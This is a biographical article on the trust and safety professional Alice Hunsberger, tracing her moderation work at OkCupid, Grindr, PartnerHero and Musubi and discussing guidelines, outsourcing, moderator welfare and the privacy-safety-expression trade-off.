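# Alice Hunsberger: a career in trust and safety, from Grindr to PartnerHero and AI moderation

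## From an online message board to Grindr

Alice Hunsberger, who also uses the name Alice Goguen Hunsberger, works in trust and safety, the field of setting and enforcing an online platform's rules to protect its users from abuse, fraud and other harm. She started as a part-time moderator at the dating site OkCupid and later ran the departments that deal with users at Grindr, the dating and social app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Since then she has worked for PartnerHero, which supplies other platforms with human moderators, and Musubi, which sells them AI moderation tools.

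The core of daily trust and safety work is content moderation, which means reviewing posts, messages, profiles and user reports and deciding what to allow, remove or punish. Moderators follow a platform's community guidelines, its published rules of conduct for users, and consult internal policies for more detail. At Grindr, trust and safety was part of customer experience, the department that handles users' questions and complaints, so Hunsberger's title there did not include "trust and safety".

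| Employer | Her work | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OkCupid | Part-time moderator, then head of customer support and trust and safety | 2010 to about 2020 |
| Grindr | Senior director, then vice president, of customer experience | About 2020 to late 2023 or early 2024 |
| PartnerHero | Vice president, trust and safety and content moderation | From late 2023 or early 2024 to mid-2025 at the latest |
| Musubi | Head of trust and safety, later listed as vice president | By July 2025 |

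Hunsberger has given two accounts of when she joined OkCupid. In a podcast interview, Click to Trust's *Alice Hunsberger on Policy, Operations and Building a Successful Career*, she tied the job to the recession of 2009. In PartnerHero's *Introducing Alice Hunsberger*, a question-and-answer page for her new employer, she said she had worked in tech since 2010, and the Institute for Security and Technology's website biography, *Alice Hunsberger*, has the same year. The safer date is 2010, though both accounts can be true if her earlier work dried up in 2009 and the moderation shifts began some months later.

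Hunsberger had probably joined Grindr by late 2020, since *Grindr's Commitment to Addressing Online Harms*, by the Grindr lawyer Shafton (2021), credited her in September 2021 with a round of policy revisions over the previous twelve months. She was still there at the end of July 2023, when the policy analyst Sengupta (2023) questioned her about Grindr's rules in *An Interview with Grindr's Alice Hunsberger*. She told Click to Trust that she had been PartnerHero's client for about three and a half years before she joined it, which puts that move in late 2023 or early 2024. By 20 July 2025 she was at Musubi, according to Navaroli (2025) in *Through to Thriving*, and the conference organiser IQPC's page *Alice Goguen Hunsberger* lists her as a vice president there for a workshop in March 2026. The IST biography still places her at PartnerHero and is out of date.

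### Record collectors, documentaries and OkCupid

In 2002, while at college, Hunsberger founded VivaLaVinyl, a message board for punk fans who traded records from one narrow branch of hardcore music. Running it, unpaid, was her first experience of moderation. The board began as a place for her friends, but as it became popular, strangers with no stake in the group joined, and some posted mainly to shock. She was also a woman running a board full of men, and she told Click to Trust that she quickly learned why a community needs written guidelines and somebody to enforce them. She ran the board for a few years and then, in her words, "quit because it was awful".

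This helps explain her later interest in guidelines. A circle of friends can get by on unwritten norms because everybody knows them. Newcomers don't, and a moderator who punishes them for breaking one will look arbitrary. In *Alice Hunsberger*, a Uses This interview about her working tools, she said that the board had taught her the dangers of running a community without solid guidelines, but also how good such a community could be.

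She took a degree in film and edited documentaries for a few years, until the recession left little of that work. A friend from a hobby was one of OkCupid's founders, and she started there as a part-time freelance moderator. She says the connection was luck, but that several years of running a message board had made her better qualified than almost anyone else the company could have found. She then became OkCupid's first customer support hire, built the support team and came to manage trust and safety as well. She stayed at the company for ten years.

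Few people outside the industry knew at the time that such jobs existed. Hunsberger told Navaroli that people were astonished to hear that a person might look at their account and decide whether it broke the rules. In All Tech Is Human's *Alice Hunsberger profile interview*, she said that entry-level jobs had since become more siloed and that her exact path probably no longer exists.

### Customer experience at Grindr

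Hunsberger told Uses This that she oversaw three departments at Grindr: trust and safety, which included content moderation; customer support; and a group that gathered users' views and represented them inside the company. When she arrived, PartnerHero was already doing much of the front-line work under contract. Part of her job was redesigning the moderators' internal software to include keyboard shortcuts and to blur disturbing images until the moderator moves the mouse over them. Her team also wrote a white paper for other platforms. *Best Practices for Gender-Inclusive Content Moderation* (Hunsberger, 2021) presents it as advice on policy, product design and moderator training.

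She had wanted the title of vice president from the start. She says the company told her during hiring that she wasn't ready, so she asked what would convince them. They agreed on terms, and she met them. She gives much of the credit to her boss, Rick Marini, who she believes took a personal risk to support her promotion. She also heard that she was too much of a cheerleader for her team. She answered that when trust and safety goes well, nothing visible happens, so colleagues think no work is being done unless the manager talks about it. This account is hers, and nobody else involved seems to have given one.

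Hunsberger had been promoted to vice president by June 2022, when she signed a company announcement with that title. How much earlier the promotion came is less certain. Her post on photo rules, *No Shirt, No Shorts, No Problem* (Hunsberger, 2022), is dated October 2022 and gives her title as vice president. But Whitlock, a trade journalist, called her senior director when covering the same rule change in *Grindr Allows Some Nudity With Photo Guidelines Updates*. The post therefore more likely dates from October 2021, and the promotion probably came in the months after it.

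Hunsberger ran customer experience at Grindr while the company went public. Wahba (2023), writing in *Fortune*, dates the listing to November 2022, and the photograph above Sengupta's interview shows Grindr's banner on the New York Stock Exchange on the 18th of that month. PartnerHero and IST both connect her with Grindr's "IPO", but they use the term loosely. In an initial public offering, a company offers its own shares to public investors for the first time. Grindr instead merged with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that raises money on the stock market first and then looks for a private business to merge with.

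### Photographs, bans and appeals

The first rule she is known to have changed at Grindr concerned profile photographs. Grindr was rejecting a quarter of all uploads, more than half of them for being too sexual. Users were confused, and some accused the moderators of bias. Grindr could not drop its limits, because Apple and Google set conditions for apps in their stores, but it could bring them closer to the stores' rules, and it began to allow underwear. EDGE Media Network's *Grindr Now Allows Underwear Profile Pics* quotes her report that rejections fell by half with no rise in users flagging nudity or pornography. A looser rule is bound to reject fewer photos, so the flagging result is more informative. It suggests that users did not mind what they were now seeing.

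A later revision allowed some images of buttocks and told moderators how to assess borderline photos. They were to ask whether the pose was sexually suggestive, whether the setting was private or sexual, and whether the picture focused on the genitals, even if they were clothed. A photo would probably pass if the answer to only one question was yes, and would fail if all three were. If two were, moderators used their own judgement. Explicit nudity always failed. Two moderators are more likely to agree on these narrower questions than on whether a photo is pornographic.

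Hunsberger (2022) explained in *Voice of the Customer* that a machine learning system checked each new profile image and approved the clearly acceptable ones. A person reviewed any that were borderline or probably in violation. Grindr chose not to let the software reject photos by itself, although that would have been cheaper, because a rejection can feel personal.

Bans followed a different procedure. Grindr's help page describes escalating penalties, from warnings to removals and temporary suspensions, with a ban as the last resort. Moderators may review a whole profile as well as the flagged item, but can open private messages only for a specific need, such as finding evidence of harassment. A banned user can appeal to a specially trained reviewer who had no part in the original decision. The user may never learn the full reason for the ban. Hunsberger defended this in November 2022, arguing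 that telling users what they had been reported for could help them work out who had reported them and expose that person to retaliation.

### Rewriting the community guidelines

Hunsberger rewrote Grindr's community guidelines twice. The first revision was one of the changes Shafton described in 2021. The second was nearly finished when Hunsberger explained it to Sengupta in July 2023. *Safer Internet Day 2023*, a post that February by Grindr's director of product for trust and safety (Shen, 2023), had listed better guidelines among the company's safety priorities.

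Hunsberger thought the existing guidelines were good, and there was no urgent need to revise them. Over time, she kept a list of each point on which users disputed a decision or moderators were unsure. She also collected other companies' guidelines, which she reads for pleasure. When the list was long enough, she worked it into the existing text.

The project added no brand-new rules. Hunsberger aimed it at decent people who break a rule because they react badly to something, or who push at a boundary without knowing quite where it is. Clearer wording would not deter someone who sells drugs on Grindr, because they already know it is forbidden. She argued that most guidelines serve moderators, giving them a list of prohibitions to point to when somebody breaks one. She wanted a text that served users by describing how to behave as well as how not to.

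Under the new plan, the guidelines would also have a few bullet points for people who read only one thing, longer sections explaining what the platform allows, and further articles for anyone who wanted more detail. The guidelines had previously sat in the app's sidebar. Grindr now planned to send them to each new user's inbox at sign-up and repeat them from time to time. It already sent suspended and banned users a message recapping the rules they had broken.

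That last step is in some tension with the policy on reasons. The two are compatible in principle, because a message can name a general rule without revealing a report. But for offences in private chats or in person, where Grindr is most careful to protect whoever complained, the message may be too vague for the user to learn much from it.

As evidence that people would read such material, Hunsberger said that around 50,000 people had read the company's message about consent and clicked through to the full help article. That is a respectable number for a help page, but it is under half of one per cent of Grindr's users, based on the roughly 11 million a month given in company publicity that Queer Forty carried. Hunsberger did not say how many people received the message, so outsiders cannot work out what share of them opened the article.

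She planned to judge the new guidelines by several measures:

- the number of user reports, and how many were good enough to act on
- warnings and bans, as a sign of whether people were breaking the rules again
- ban appeals, especially "zero knowledge" ones, apparently those from users with no idea what they had done
- public reviews of the app.

She hoped that warnings, bans and appeals would all fall. It would be hard to tell whether better explanation of the rules had caused a fall. The rules were hardly changing, but Grindr was changing other things in the same period, including its automated detection, and any of these could affect the same numbers. The number of bans also depends on how many cases moderators get through.

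Appeals are the hardest of these to interpret. Hunsberger thought people often appeal because they don't understand the problem or hope to talk their way back in, and seldom because a moderator made a mistake. In the same publicity, the company put moderation accuracy above 99 per cent. *Behind every swipe* (2023), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's investigation of working conditions at dating apps, gives some reason for caution. A former Grindr moderator told the Bureau that the team made mistakes that more staff could have prevented. Even if the company's figure is right, it covers all moderation decisions, and those appealed are not a random sample, since wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal. The share of appeals that succeed would help show how often moderators were at fault, but Grindr does not appear to have published it.

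Grindr does not appear to have published any results for the new guidelines either. By April 2025 the guidelines opened with a quick-read version, followed by a long one with links to further articles, much as Hunsberger had planned. They told users to ask for consent before sending explicit photos and offered polite sentences for turning somebody down. Some of this was older than her project. Before she arrived, Grindr's "Kindr" campaign had already asked users to say what they liked instead of what they didn't, as the Daily Dot reported at its launch.

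### The same message from two senders

Harassment shows why such guidelines are hard to write. Hunsberger told Click to Trust that some users reported one person's message as harassment but had a long and happy conversation with someone else who sent practically the same message. She said the difference was whether they found the sender attractive.

A rule can't depend on how the recipient feels about a photograph, because people need to know what the rule requires before they act, and a sender can't know in advance how a stranger will react. Moderators can't know either, since their only sign of the recipient's feelings is the report. A platform that punished people on reports alone would also end up punishing those its users found least attractive, and on a dating app that could easily depend on age, race or body type.

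A rule can be based on what the sender controls. Under the 2025 guidelines, users should get consent before sending explicit messages and move on after a refusal, and they may not repeat toxic behaviour. These rules don't require guessing anyone's taste, but they don't cover a clumsy first message that is neither explicit nor repeated. Hunsberger conceded that how to judge such a message depends on context, which takes a lot of time to examine properly.

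Statements about preferred partners raise a related difficulty. A member of a minority who wants to date only people of the same background may be looking for safety and shared experience. Hunsberger did not think this equivalent to a white user asking for white people only, though the wording is similar. Age is even harder to judge. Older users complained of discrimination when young ones refused them, while some younger users felt preyed upon by older ones, so each side could claim to be the weaker. Grindr's published rules depend partly on phrasing. Grindr invites users to say whom they want, even by naming a group, but prohibits "no one from" statements aimed at a marginalised group. It also bans "only" statements that discriminate against such groups, and moderators still have to decide which groups count as marginalised.

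### Machine learning and the Spectrum Labs partnership

Grindr was meanwhile trying to find violations before anyone reported them. On 24 June 2022 (some copies of the post carry later dates), it announced a partnership with Spectrum Labs, which made machine learning systems for moderation. In *Spectrum Labs Partnership*, Hunsberger (2022) explained the problems with the existing methods. User reports supplied context but came after the fact. Keyword filters could act earlier, but they flagged many innocent messages, fell behind as slang changed, and did not account for context.

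Grindr's rules on selling sex list "generous" among the code words for paid arrangements. A keyword filter that blocks the word will also block somebody describing a generous friend, but allowing the word means missing messages that use it as code. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories, can take the surrounding words into account.

The models were to tackle drugs, solicitation and underage users first, and harassment afterwards. Hunsberger hoped eventually to have tools that would encourage friendlier behaviour. She gave no reason for the order, but it runs roughly from the clearer rules to the less clear. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a message offers drugs for sale, but whether it counts as harassment may depend on the recipient, as her own example shows. A model trained on user reports would therefore learn users' tastes as well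 as the signs of harassment.

Spectrum and Grindr's trust and safety team were to train the models together, specifically for Grindr's users, because a system built for a general audience could mistake ordinary talk on a sex-positive queer app for a violation. Hunsberger promised only that the models would be as accurate and fair as the two companies could make them. She did not define fairness or commit Grindr to publishing error rates, either for all users or for any group among them. Her firmest commitments were that any user could appeal an automated decision and have a person review it, and that Grindr would introduce the models carefully over the next year. Appeals protect people whom the software wrongly bans, but not the victims of offenders it misses.

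Hunsberger also said the partnership would give moderators more time for difficult cases, and she hoped it would improve their mental health. But a worker who left Grindr in 2023 told TBIJ that the company had delayed projects to keep banned users out and to reduce moderators' exposure to material such as child abuse images, and had put cost-cutting and revenue first. The worker did not mention Spectrum. Grindr replied that it would "continue to invest heavily" in automation that shields moderators from distressing content.

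## Outsourced moderation and the move to PartnerHero

When a platform outsources moderation, another company employs the moderators. In an article for PartnerHero's website on the pros and cons of this arrangement, Hunsberger wrote that the client sets policy and strategy, while the outsourcing firm recruits, trains and schedules the moderators, checks their decisions and usually provides psychological support. Because the firm has many clients and operates from several countries, it can cover nights and extra languages, and it can add people for a busy season and move them elsewhere afterwards.

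The client gives up some control over hiring in return, and the moderators know less about the company whose rules they enforce. Privacy rules and contracts may also keep moderators from seeing raw user data needed for investigations. Hunsberger recommended a mix of in-house and outsourced staff even for small start-ups. She had once added outside help to an in-house team, and had also brought in-house specialists into a fully outsourced team, probably Grindr's.

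Price is a major reason to outsource. PartnerHero, whose staff were mostly in Honduras and the Philippines, advertised those places to clients as a source of "substantial cost savings". TBIJ found that the dating app Hinge paid its American moderators $20 to $30 an hour until it laid them off in 2021, and that their replacements in Guatemala, employed by the outsourcing firm Telus, cost about a quarter as much.

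Hunsberger told Click to Trust that few people realise how low outsourcing firms' margins are. An outsourcing firm has to pay somebody for every hour it sells, whereas a software company can sell the same program again at little extra cost. The client's fee covers the moderator's wage plus a markup, which pays for trainers, recruiters, offices and managers like her. If the client bargains the fee down, the firm has little profit to give up, so it cuts wages or training and support. Her interviewer suggested that looking for the cheapest firm was sometimes morally questionable, and Hunsberger replied that it always was.

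Niamh McIntyre, who reported the dating-app investigation, is less sympathetic to the firms. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *My two years reporting on Big Tech’s hidden scandal* (2025), she noted that the outsourcing firm Teleperformance had made $589 million in a year and its client TikTok's parent company $33 billion, and argued that both could afford to pay moderators more. Hunsberger may still be right about the margins, since a firm can make a large total profit from a thin margin on each worker. A firm that raises wages on its own also risks losing the contract. Mark Graham, who directs the labour research unit Fairwork, told the Bureau that the jobs are very easy to move between countries, which creates "a race to the bottom".

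Outsourcing also divides responsibility for moderators' health. Google's wellness standards make suppliers "solely responsible" for giving moderators access to mental health support, although Google reviews whether they comply. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* criticises outsourcing for distancing technology companies from responsibility for the work. In a report for NYU Stern written during the coronavirus pandemic, Paul Barrett recommended ending outsourcing. Hunsberger thinks moderation can be outsourced decently, and part of her job at PartnerHero was to sell that idea.

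### From client to employee

PartnerHero had worked for Grindr since 2017. Hunsberger said she expanded the scope of the contract she inherited "a little bit". TBIJ describes a larger change over a longer period, in which PartnerHero first recruited general customer support staff but gradually took on most of Grindr's moderation. Two of TBIJ's sources said that by November 2023 Grindr had only three internal safety staff left and PartnerHero's teams handled all the moderation, including complicated legal requests.

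Both accounts can be true. Grindr had ordered staff back to offices in August 2023, and the union representing them said this forced out almost half of the company's 178 employees. Grindr said the union's claims were "without merit". TBIJ links those departures to the shrinking of the safety team, but does not say who decided to give PartnerHero more of the work or how much of the change happened under Hunsberger.

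After many years in the dating industry, Hunsberger wanted something new. She asked Mercer Smith, a vice president at PartnerHero, what it was like to work for an outsourcing firm, and the conversation led to a job, she later told the company. PartnerHero was deciding where to expand, and it put her in charge of its trust and safety and content moderation business line. She worked with sales and marketing as well as operations, and was responsible for growth.

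When Hunsberger wrote about outsourcing in this period, she had been both a moderator and a client and knew what each could reasonably complain about, but she was also looking for customers. In *Outsourcing with integrity*, an undated guide for prospective clients, she criticises the industry's low prices and poor ethics, then invites the reader to book a meeting with her.

### Quality scores and the purpose of a rule

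A client can't watch thousands of decisions being made in another country, so it relies on numbers. The most common is the quality score, the share of a moderator's checked decisions that a reviewer judges to follow the policy. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, part of the Trust & Safety Professional Association's training material for the profession, describes the usual method, in which someone regularly reviews a sample of decisions to see whether they were right.

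Hunsberger objects that "right" here means right according to the written policy. A team can follow the letter of the policy but miss its spirit. It then scores 99 out of 100 and thinks it is doing well, while the client sees user complaints and wonders why the moderators keep getting things wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a dating app prohibits phone numbers in profiles because scammers use them to draw people away to services the app can't monitor. Its moderators check 1,000 profiles in a week. Forty belong to scammers who get around the rule by telling readers to look for the same username on another messaging service, and the moderators approve them because they contain no phone number. Another twenty belong to ordinary users who have listed a suicide helpline, and the moderators reject them, as the rule requires. A reviewer then samples 100 decisions, finds one mistake, a phone number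 that a moderator overlooked, and gives a score of 99.

On average, six of those 100 decisions will concern the scammers or the helplines, and the reviewer will mark all six correct. Judged by the rule's purpose, the team got about 93 right. A larger sample would not reveal the problem, because the reviewer is applying the same rule as the moderators. A moderator who had followed the rule's purpose in all six cases would have been marked down and scored 93 instead of 99.

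The professional association's material supports her general point. It lists policy that doesn't align with a platform's goals as a likely cause of bad decisions, particularly when the policy is too simple or enforced rigidly. It also recommends looking at appeals, which expose wrongful removals well. In the invented case, appeals would alert the client to the helpline users but not to the approved scammers, who would have no reason to appeal.

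Hunsberger wants clients to explain why each rule exists and what value it serves, so that moderators can notice when a rule's wording doesn't match its purpose. Moderators should then be able to say that the policy is unclear. She also wants the client and the outsourcing firm to agree on which outcomes matter most, and clients to share more internal information with the firm's managers and team leads.

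Moderators can report a flawed rule to the client rather than each deciding what it should have said. If they decided for themselves, one might allow a helpline number while another removed it, and the consistency that quality checks are meant to protect would be lost. In the invented case, after a moderator reported the problem, the client would rewrite the rule to cover directions to other services and exempt helplines, which would make the quality score useful again.

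This doesn't happen more often partly because an outsourcing firm has to defer to its client, which makes it awkward to criticize the client's policy. Outsourcing firms also commonly check their own moderators' work, and Hunsberger warns in her guide that some gloss over problems to get a high score. Explaining policy also takes time, and she concedes that companies often outsource because they don't want to put in that time.

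Moderators may not have time to think about purpose either. TBIJ reports that Hinge's moderators complained in July 2020 that their target had risen from 35 profiles an hour to 52, which cuts the average time for each from about 100 seconds to 70. In her research on moderators in India, Tania Chatterjee found that they often prioritised items they could assess quickly (University of Queensland, 2025). As a result, harmful posts could stay up and harmless ones could come down.

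Hunsberger advises dissatisfied clients to tell the outsourcing firm bluntly what needs fixing, say what resources they will provide, and warn that they will otherwise go to a competitor. Graham blames the same threat for driving down wages. Hunsberger's version can help moderators only if the client is asking for better work and is willing to pay for it.

### How moderators should be treated

Hunsberger considers wellness programmes essential but insufficient. She told Click to Trust that moderators should have support both inside and outside the company, because some would rather talk to somebody they see at the office and others to somebody with a different employer. In July 2025 she told Navaroli that it was impossible to do the work without being affected.

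She thinks everyday respect matters at least as much, though people discuss it less. Technology companies have historically given moderators and support staff the lowest pay and the least influence. She wants fair pay, leaders who have done the job themselves, and career paths planned as carefully as engineers'. She treats high staff turnover as a warning sign. She also argues that moderators at a public company feel less valued if they hold no shares in it. Outsourced moderators work for the supplier, so the client's share scheme would not normally include them.

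Her most specific worry is about moderators who can't afford to leave. They may earn too much to give up the job but too little to take time off and recover, so they may tell their managers, and themselves, that everything is fine. She wants firms to teach them other skills and help them move to different work. In her article for PartnerHero's website, she argued that an outsourcing firm can do this better than an in-house team because its many clients give it more kinds of jobs to offer.

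In her guide, she claimed that PartnerHero met a high standard. She wrote that its entry-level moderators earned 10 to 20 per cent more than those at competitors and that the company retained 97 per cent of its employees each month. She called that rate "industry-leading", and it may have been, but a monthly rate makes retention look higher than an annual one. If it held steady, about 69 of every 100 employees would remain after a year. She named no competitors and gave no wages, so outsiders can't check the pay comparison.

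The guide also proposes a limit on productive time, the part of a shift that a moderator spends working through cases. The limit is 80 per cent, and well below that for people who review the worst material. Hunsberger wrote that PartnerHero had evidence that the limit benefited everyone, but she did not present it. The company was also working with others to publish minimum standards for pay, benefits, wellness support and productive time, but it is unclear whether they ever did.

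### The Bureau's investigation

TBIJ's article came out in November 2023, around the time Hunsberger changed jobs. McIntyre had interviewed more than 40 current and former workers in seven countries from Grindr, Bumble and Match Group, which owns Hinge and Tinder. They included 14 former Grindr moderators. McIntyre told Global Dating Insights, in *Behind the Scenes of Dating App Safety*, that most of the interviewees were moderators and safety specialists but some were executives, and that she had also reviewed company documents.

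Nearly all of the 14 described traumatic conditions. The Grindr team in San Pedro Sula, Honduras, handled billing questions as well as reports of sexual assault, murder and child sexual abuse. One worker recalled three colleagues leaving on one day after a user emailed images of child abuse. Another reported attempting suicide several times during and after the job. A woman whom TBIJ calls Ana left in 2019 with anxiety and depression, and said she was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. She had been afraid that other outsourcing firms wouldn't hire her if she complained, a trap similar to the one Hunsberger later described.

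Moderators on the team had to keep a quality score of at least 92 per cent. In the invented case above, a moderator who acted on the purpose of the rule would have scored only one point above that minimum. Three workers who left PartnerHero in 2023 felt the company had unfairly penalised them or ended their contracts after it changed how it assessed them. Ana said it had tried to dismiss her when she was too ill to meet her productivity targets, and that she eventually received severance worth five months' pay. PartnerHero's founder, Shervin Talieh, had criticised "productivity-obsessed managers" at other companies.

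Before 2020, according to members of the team, the main support was talking to a human resources employee who had just finished a psychology degree. In 2020 PartnerHero contracted an outside therapy provider and added subsidised mental health care to its insurance, though several later employees said they had not known about these benefits. In November 2022 it hired a wellness coordinator with a background in clinical psychology. One recent worker still called the wellness programme "worthless", because the staff asked the same few questions and suggested deep breaths or a day off. TBIJ also reports that Grindr's American management had rejected proposals for better support, one of which would have included contractors, but does not say when or which managers rejected them.

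PartnerHero replied that everyone on the Grindr team in Honduras had medical and mental health plans and access to an employee assistance programme, with additional benefits for moderators. It also said it was committed to employee welfare and had worked with Grindr to develop processes and training. Grindr described their collaboration in similar terms and called its own safety and legal teams "sufficiently resourced". It told PinkNews, for *Grindr partner working conditions revealed in damning new report* (2023), that it had "full confidence" in its team and partners. In these published replies, neither company addressed the individual dismissals or the 92 per cent threshold. Workers could still have been unaware of the benefits PartnerHero listed.

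Fourteen people who agreed to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of the team, and those with bad experiences had more reason to come forward. But the investigation also included three former employees of another firm, TaskUs, who described their working conditions as broadly good, though one said the pay was far too low. The Honduran accounts also resemble those from elsewhere. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* describes interviews by the labour-rights group Equidem with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, some of whom reported long hours without breaks and repeated exposure to disturbing videos.

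Of the events in TBIJ's article, Ana's illness and the lack of therapy before 2020 came before Hunsberger joined Grindr. PartnerHero hired the wellness coordinator while she was running the department that was its client. The disputed departures of 2023 may have come before or after she left. The article does not name her or identify who at either company set the quality threshold, and it does not show whether she supported or opposed better conditions.

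### PartnerHero since the report

Hunsberger does not appear to have responded publicly to the investigation. About seven months into her new job, she described PartnerHero to Click to Trust as an ethical outsourcing company. Her guide is the main evidence of what PartnerHero offered moderators during her tenure, but she doesn't specify in it which benefits were new. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism repeated the "worthless" remark in its 2025 article, but it had already published that quotation in 2023, so the remark isn't evidence of conditions after she arrived.

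Crescendo, a company of 20 people that sold AI customer service, bought PartnerHero while Hunsberger was there or soon after she left. It announced the purchase on 2 October 2024, when PartnerHero had 3,000 staff and more than 200 customers (Crescendo, 2024). Talieh joined Crescendo's leadership. Crescendo said it charged for outcomes instead of labour, because charging for labour set a supplier's interests against its client's. Hunsberger also wanted suppliers and clients to focus on outcomes, but these are harder to define in moderation than in customer service. A customer can usually say whether their problem is solved, while the people affected by a moderation decision often want opposite things.

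PartnerHero was still publishing advice for trust and safety managers on its website in May 2025. Crescendo's current page about the merged business lists chat, email and telephone support but does not mention content moderation. The company may still provide moderation, but it no longer features it prominently when presenting PartnerHero to customers.

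## Writing and speaking about trust and safety

Hunsberger began speaking publicly about her profession while she was still at Grindr. She belonged to the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on online platform safety, and persuaded several other members to make a podcast, Trust in Tech. The announcement, Integrity Institute's *Presenting*, is undated, but it mentions the Institute's recent first anniversary and layoffs across the industry, so it probably dates from late 2022. For the first episode, she interviewed Katie Harbath, who had worked on elections at Facebook, on what people misunderstand about the work. Hunsberger and Talha Baig made up the podcast team, and she also edited and produced episodes. The podcast was still running in November 2026, but the Integrity Institute lists Olivia Conti and Sarah Godlewski as hosts of the latest episodes.

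In early 2024 she started Trust & Safety Insider, a weekly newsletter at Everything in Moderation, Ben Whitelaw's publication about content moderation and internet regulation. That April, she said in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Watch Out, AI is Getting More Persuasive* that strangers often asked her for advice on LinkedIn and that the newsletter let her share her answers more widely. The newsletter was still running in 2026. An edition about Wikipedia came out the same week that Whitelaw (2026), in *The other AI alignment problem, Discord takes a guess*, invited readers to join him and Hunsberger on 28 September to discuss misconceptions about the profession. The site still listed the newsletter on 30 November, when Whitelaw (2026) published *Owen Bennett on online safety enforcement in 2026 and what comes next*.

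Ctrl-Alt-Speech is a weekly news podcast by Whitelaw and Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt. Hunsberger introduced the two at a party during the 2023 TrustCon, a conference for the profession, and jokingly took credit for the podcast. She was its first stand-in host and a guest at its first live recording, *Live at TrustCon 2024* (2024).

### Privacy, safety and self-expression

The idea Hunsberger explains most often is a triangle with privacy, safety and self-expression at its corners. Most people in trust and safety know it. Rachel Kowert, a research psychologist who works on safety in video games, jokes in *The Safety Triforce* (2025) that people in the field may have had a hundred conversations about it, and she recommends an interview with Hunsberger as an overview.

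Hunsberger told Click to Trust that every platform has to choose a position within the triangle of privacy, self-expression and safety, because none can go all the way to one corner without compromising the other two. A platform with perfect privacy could not investigate a complaint about threats. One with unlimited self-expression would have to let users publish each other's home addresses. A platform focused only on safety might demand everyone's identity papers and read all their messages.

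She says the choice depends on who the users are, which country they live in, what the platform is for, and what its founders and chief executive believe. Services that lead people to meet in person, such as Airbnb, DoorDash and dating apps, tend to favour safety over self-expression. Strangers need to trust each other before they meet, and they can talk about whatever they like once they have, so these services are likely to restrict political speech more than a discussion site. They also face worse harms, and when somebody reports an assault at a meeting, there may be nothing on the platform to prove it.

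Hunsberger's two dating-app employers had similar views on self-expression, but OkCupid, like its parent company Match Group, gave more weight to safety, while Grindr gave more to privacy. She said police in some places can arrest people just for having Grindr's logo on their phones. She also said Grindr did not want any personal data about anybody, because a database of the world's queer people would be a terrible risk in the wrong hands. This is an overstatement, since Grindr handled its users' photographs and messages, but the risk explains why the company would hesitate to collect more. According to Hunsberger, the same risk led the US government to order Grindr's Chinese owner to sell it to an American company.

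The same identity check can affect two users differently. If a dating app asks everyone to photograph their passport, a man in San Francisco gains some assurance that his date is who he says he is, and the police will have a name if something goes wrong. A man in a country that criminalises homosexuality gets the same protection, but the app now holds a record connecting his legal name to it, which the police could seize or a hacker could publish.

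For the second man, privacy is a form of safety. Hunsberger makes the same point about LGBTQ users, but the triangle obscures it by putting privacy and safety at separate corners. The triangle becomes more useful if the platform also asks whom each user needs protection from. In a later Trust in Tech episode, Godlewski and her guest Theodora Skeadas start from the same three-way tension but also discuss cases where putting privacy first helps keep a community safe.

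The triangle also doesn't measure how much a platform has to give up. If the app deleted each passport photo after checking it, users would lose less privacy and the app would keep much of the benefit. Hunsberger's claim is only about the extremes, so it allows such improvements. But a company could easily cite the triangle to excuse a loss that better engineering would have avoided.

### Letting users judge their own risks

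Hunsberger doesn't think platforms can resolve these conflicts for their users. She wants them to offer a wide range of privacy, security and safety tools, teach people to assess their own risks, and let them choose. One user may stay anonymous because their family would throw them out if they knew. Another, who is out and lives in San Francisco, may not worry about privacy but refuse to meet a stranger who reveals nothing. She thinks it is acceptable for their interests to clash. She argues that uniform schemes seem good in theory but fail people in unusual situations, especially marginalised users, whom companies often leave out of focus groups and design sessions.

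Hunsberger's example of good teaching is Grindr's Holistic Security Guide. Grindr for Equality, the company's social justice arm, produced it with nonprofits and advocacy groups before she joined. She told Click to Trust that she loved the project, but gave no figures on how many people used it or whether it changed what they did.

This approach works best for risks that users can see and control, such as showing their faces, rather than for weaknesses in a company's servers, which they can't inspect. In July 2025 hackers breached Tea, an app where women anonymously shared experiences with men they had dated, and tens of thousands of selfies and photo IDs leaked. The app seems to have had minimal security, according to the news summary in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). No guide could have taught Tea's users to discover that in advance. They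 needed the company to protect the images properly or not keep them. That is closer to what Hunsberger says about Grindr's caution with data than to her advice for users.

Encryption is harder still, because the person who chooses privacy may not be the one who needs protection. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. This protects a gay user's conversations from the police, hackers and the platform's own staff. It also stops the platform from scanning messages on its servers for images of child abuse or for an adult's attempts to groom a child. The child can still report the messages, but only if they recognise what is happening.

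Hunsberger says encryption and child safety are "both good", and complains that people campaign for their favourite cause without seeing that it may compromise somebody else's safety. That is a fair description of the debate, but it doesn't settle what a platform should do. Asking users to assess their own risks doesn't settle it either, because an abuser would choose encryption and the child in the photographs has no say.

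Governments have increasingly made the decision themselves. When Britain began requiring age checks for online pornography in July 2025, Platformer linked to reports that people had to submit selfies to visit forums about cider, and that a video game's photo mode could fool some of the checks. Both failures are consistent with Hunsberger's criticism of uniform schemes, but neither shows that children would be better off judging the risk alone. Britain, Greece and Malaysia have since moved to ban children from social media. In November 2026 Whitelaw wrote that the implementation of age checks had "left a lot to be desired".

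Kowert proposes a different triangle, made up of policy, tooling and education. A platform has to build all three, and they strengthen each other, whereas it has to weigh privacy, safety and self-expression against one another. Kowert also wants more education, particularly for the moderators and managers who run gaming communities. She cites research on Minecraft servers which found that community guidelines predicted low disruption better than moderation did. People who can't assess a risk themselves can still benefit from a well-run community. Hunsberger evidently sees value in the model, since IQPC advertised a March 2026 workshop by her and Kowert that covered the same three elements.

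### The case for speaking up

That workshop, "Becoming a Vocal Advocate", was mainly about how to persuade other people that trust and safety matters. Hunsberger told All Tech Is Human that the biggest barrier she had met was a misunderstanding of the field's value. Companies often see it as a cost centre, a department that spends money without earning any, so they don't give it the resources for long-term improvements. Outside the industry, people tend to describe a battle between platforms and users, which leaves out the staff trying to protect those users and plays down problems that begin elsewhere in society. She thinks practitioners should respond by publicly explaining their difficult decisions, including the trade-offs.

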